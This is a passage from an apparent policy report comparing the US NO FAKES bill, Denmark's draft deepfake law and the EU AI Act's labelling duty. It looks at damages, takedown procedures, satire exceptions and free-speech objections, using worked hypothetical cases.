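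### What a victim could recover

The bill sets minimum damages for each work that contains an unauthorised replica:

| Defendant | Minimum damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that made no such effort | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work |

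A victim who can prove a larger loss receives that amount instead, plus any profits from the use not already counted in that loss. A court can add punitive damages for wilful violations.

Under California's ordinary statute, the schoolteacher in the invented mattress advertisement would receive $750 and risk paying the company's legal bill. The federal bill would give her at least $25,000. If she lost, she would have to pay the company's lawyers only if she had sued in bad faith. The film star would still receive the $2,150,000 she could get in California. A minimum that doesn't depend on a modelling fee fits the dignity objection better, because the company has used both women without permission.

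Under the bill, a company also can't escape liability by showing viewers a notice that the replica is unauthorised or made with AI.

The bill would also make claims against platforms easier, because it would count as an intellectual property law under section 230. Karen Hepp's argument would therefore work in replica cases in every federal court. The bill would preserve most state replica laws that existed on 2 January 2025, the day after California's newest ones took effect.

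### A satirical video under the takedown rules

Suppose a governor has cut spending on road repairs. A comedian who works under a pseudonym posts a realistic AI video, captioned "AI parody", in which the governor praises the savings while his car sinks into a pothole.

The governor's lawyer sends the video site a notice identifying the governor and the video. The lawyer has to state a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised and that none of the bill's exceptions applies. The replica is unauthorised, but an exception may well apply. The bill exempts satire and parody, along with commentary, criticism and scholarship, if the use is "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest".

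To keep its protection from liability, the site must remove the video as soon as it feasibly can. It must also block later uploads that match the video's *digital fingerprint*, a code computed from the file. Copies already on the site need separate notices, and a re-edited version may not match the fingerprint.

The site could decide that the video is obviously satire and leave it up. If a court later disagreed, the site would owe at least $25,000, and perhaps far more if the court also thought the site had not tried to comply. The bill limits a site to paying actual damages if it reasonably believed that a video wasn't a digital replica, but not if it reasonably believed that the video was satire. One pothole joke earns the site almost nothing, so it will probably take the video down.

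The site then tells the comedian, who can send a counter-notice. This must explain, under penalty of perjury, why the video is lawful. The comedian has to give a name and address, agree to be sued in a US federal court and sign by hand in front of a notary. (Under US copyright law, an electronic signature is enough.)

Even then, the site doesn't have to put the video back. If it chooses to, it sends the governor a copy of the counter-notice and waits at least 14 days. Under the copyright rules, by contrast, a platform that wants full protection has to restore the material within 14 business days unless the complainant sues. If the governor sues over the pothole video, the site must keep it down, or take it down again, before any judge has considered whether it is satire.

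The governor's lawyer can find out who the comedian is without waiting for a counter-notice, by asking a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the site to hand over any identifying information it has. The clerk must issue the subpoena if the paperwork is in order, and no judge first considers whether the claim has merit. This would be very useful to Mark Torres or Loiek, neither of whom knew whom to sue, but alarming for a comedian with a day job in the governor's highways department.

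The comedian should win at trial, since a joke about a politician's budget is a very clear case of satire. But winning plaintiffs recover their legal fees automatically, while winning defendants recover theirs only if the claim was made in bad faith.

Anyone who knowingly misrepresents in a notice that a replica is unauthorised, or that no exception applies, owes at least $25,000. Failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as knowing misrepresentation. The same penalty applies to counter-notices, so a comedian who signed one without thinking could owe $25,000, five times the minimum for posting an unlawful video.

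### The free-speech dispute

On 30 September 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and the bill's other main sponsor, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Cruz had voted for the bill in committee but thought it wasn't ready. He worried that it could apply to the AI images and videos that President Trump regularly shares, or to satire from sites such as The Onion. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

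Blackburn answered that the bill wouldn't threaten free speech and was a tool against online scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Her description fits the dental plan advertisement that used Tom Hanks's face, but it doesn't answer Cruz, who was asking about videos that aren't scams. Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is" and pointed to its hearings and revisions, but a bill can still be too broad after many hearings.

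The sponsors had made a better case earlier. Coons called the bill a "real compromise" at the June committee meeting, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill does contain exceptions for news, documentaries and parody, and a summary from Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, adds that the sponsors included the counter-notice to protect free speech. On this account, The Onion has little to fear, because it can afford a notary and its videos are satire.

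The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, thinks the bill's exceptions are too narrow. *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, which FIRE wrote about an earlier version, gives the hypothetical example of a teacher who shows ten-year-olds an AI video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. The bill exempts historical portrayals unless they create a false impression that the person really took part. FIRE argues that this condition nullifies the exception, because a realistic recreation will always look authentic.

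The present bill addresses classroom use by excluding accredited nonprofit schools and their employees when they act without a commercial purpose. FIRE's argument still matters for independent filmmakers, but it seems overstated because a clear label would usually prevent a false impression, even though a label isn't a defence by itself.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, makes a stronger objection. The bill exempts only a closed list of uses, but First Amendment protection isn't limited to a list. The First Amendment also doesn't require speech to be "bona fide" or to serve the public interest, and an angry politician could argue that an insulting video meets neither condition. The student's clip of a dead comedian falling down a manhole might fail this test because it doesn't comment on anything.

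People who accept the dignity objection may not mind that, since it isn't obvious why a stranger should be free to use someone's face in a pointless joke. But the First Amendment protects even pointless speech, and a court would apply it whatever Congress had put on the list. The bill also lets a counter-notice rely on any "valid legal defense", which presumably includes the First Amendment.

The bill avoids two faults that led a federal judge to strike down California's law on election deepfakes. It confines most claims to the person portrayed, their heirs and licensees, although record companies can sue over their exclusive artists. It also covers both flattering and damaging replicas. But like California's law, it requires no proof of injury, which the judge also criticised, though its supporters would say that losing control of one's likeness is itself an injury.

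The takedown procedure seems to be a bigger problem than the exceptions. FIRE predicts that platforms will "delete first and ask questions never", and the pothole example suggests that the prediction is broadly right. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told Roll Call much the same. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined a letter asking the committee not to advance the bill, and Mullin (2026) warns in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. YouTube and TikTok support the bill, although they would have to run the takedown system. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supports it, and its open letter has more than 16,000 signatures.

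Congress could fix much of this without weakening the right. It could drop the notary requirement and require platforms to restore a video after a proper counter-notice unless a judge orders otherwise. It could also protect a platform that reasonably believes a video is satire, as the bill already protects one that reasonably believes a video isn't a replica. The governor could still sue the comedian, but couldn't get the video taken down just by filing a complaint.

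### Denmark's draft

Denmark's culture minister announced plans for a deepfake law on 24 April 2025, and the government published a draft for consultation that July. According to an analysis on Mondaq, one of the draft's two new provisions protects performers against imitations of their performances, and the other protects everyone against realistic digital imitations of their personal characteristics, such as their face and voice.

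As of 1 June 2026, the amendment was still a proposal with a planned start date of 1 July, according to IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service on intellectual property. There is no confirmed report that it took effect then or that anyone has used it. Any final statute may differ from the draft.

The Danish draft bars anyone from making such an imitation available to the public without the consent of the person imitated, and the protection lasts for 50 years after that person's death (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It applies even if the person isn't famous and the imitation isn't used to sell anything. A family that keeps a dead relative's likeness private would have the same 50 years of protection as a film star's estate, whereas the American bill could give that family only ten.

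Denmark's exception for satire is broader than the American one in that it has no test of public interest. It covers imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, criticism of power or social criticism, but not those that are misinformation and could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The exception would easily cover the pothole video, but probably not a supposed parody in which a health minister told people with diabetes to stop taking insulin.

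The Danish draft relies on the EU's Digital Services Act to get imitations removed. That act already requires hosting services to accept notices about illegal content, and a service that learns of such content and does nothing can lose its protection from liability. By making unauthorised imitations illegal, Denmark would give victims a clear legal ground to cite in a notice.

This procedure would be easier for the comedian. The platform would have to give reasons for removing the video. On all but small platforms, the comedian would have at least six months to complain online for free, and the platform couldn't leave the decision entirely to software. The comedian could then take the dispute to an independent body, though its decision wouldn't bind the platform. None of these steps requires a notary. A cautious platform might still remove too much, but it would be harder for it to ignore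 the comedian's complaint.

A Danish rule could make a video unlawful only in Denmark, so a platform could hide it from Danish users and leave it up for everyone else.

### Whether copyright is the right home

Critics object that a person's face doesn't belong in a copyright statute. Copyright rewards authors for creating works, but people don't create their own faces. Authors can usually sell their copyright, so treating a likeness the same way might encourage people to see it as something to trade. A personality right would make it clearer that the law protects the person. IP Helpdesk also notes the mismatch, since the proposal uses copyright law to deal with identity, privacy, reputation and public trust.

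The usual reply is that platforms already have well-tested systems for removing material that infringes copyright, and the European Parliamentary Research Service describes the draft as a way to trigger the Digital Services Act's procedures. This explains why Denmark might want a clear statutory ban, but not why it should put the ban in the Copyright Act. Those procedures cover every kind of illegal content, so a ban in a separate personality statute would trigger them just as well.

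Germany's rule on consent to portraits comes from a 1907 statute on copyright in art and photography, but German courts developed it into one of the strongest protections of the person in Europe. Which statute contains the right therefore matters less than whether people can sell it outright and whether their wishes limit what their heirs can do with it.

The American bill is more open to the criticism on those points than the Danish draft, because it calls the right a property right and lets heirs transfer it freely after the person's death. Its sponsors had a strong reason to classify the right as intellectual property, since section 230 makes an exception for intellectual property law. They could have written a separate exception for replicas, but that would have meant reopening section 230, one of the most fiercely defended statutes in American internet law.

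### The EU's labelling duty

The European Union's AI Act also deals with deepfakes, but it requires disclosure, not consent. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Under an amendment agreed in May 2026, systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply with this marking requirement.

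Article 50 also requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial, except in purely personal, non-professional activity. For an evidently satirical, artistic or fictional work, the disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil it. Unlike this report, the Act counts fake places and events as deepfakes as well as fake people, but only if they would falsely appear authentic.

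The sausage company could satisfy Article 50 with the label it already uses. The Act doesn't require the campaigner's consent or entitle her relatives to compensation. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the money goes to the state. Someone whose face appears in an unlabelled video can complain to a regulator, which may not act.

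Some critics think even this is too much. Mike Masnick argued on Techdirt in August 2026 that the Act addresses a threat that never really materialised, and that its burden will fall mostly on people who use AI properly. He was mainly criticising hidden marks in AI-written text. His claim about the threat is hard to accept for fake video, given what happened to Hanks and Loiek, but he may be right about the burden, because honest advertisers will label their videos while fraudsters will use tools that leave no mark.

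### A propaganda clip that sells nothing

| | NO FAKES bill | Danish draft |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | No vote yet in the full Senate | Planned for 1 July 2026, start unconfirmed |
| Who has the right | Everyone | Everyone, with a separate rule for performers |
| Commercial use required | No | No |
| Term after death | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | 50 years |
| Satire | Exempt if "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest" | Exempt unless it is seriously dangerous misinformation |
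| If the uploader objects to removal | The platform may restore the video but doesn't have to | The platform must consider a free complaint |

The NO FAKES bill and the Danish draft would both cover a propaganda clip that sells nothing, unlike most American and British likeness laws. Under the NO FAKES bill, Jikh could have told TikTok and Instagram to remove the fake videos about Canada and asked for a subpoena to find out who had posted them. If each of the six scripted versions of his clip counts as a separate work, an individual who posted all six would owe him at least $30,000, and a company would owe $150,000. Under the Danish draft, he could have had the videos removed for viewers in Denmark.

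In practice he would have had to keep sending notices, because the fingerprint rule catches copies of a video that the platform has already removed, but not a new video with the same face and a different script. The network behind the videos posted thousands of them, and its operators may live in countries that would not enforce an American judgment.

Volodymyr Zelenskyy could have used the American bill against the surrender video too, because it protects any "human being, living or dead" and doesn't require citizenship. He could have sent notices to American platforms, but he probably couldn't have recovered anything from the people who made the fake. Article 50 would have required at most a label on the video, and propagandists trying to mislead an army would have been very unlikely to add one.

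Neither proposal would help against the cloned speeches of Adolf Hitler. The longest possible American term would have ended in 2015 and the Danish one in 1995, and before those dates his heirs would have held the right.
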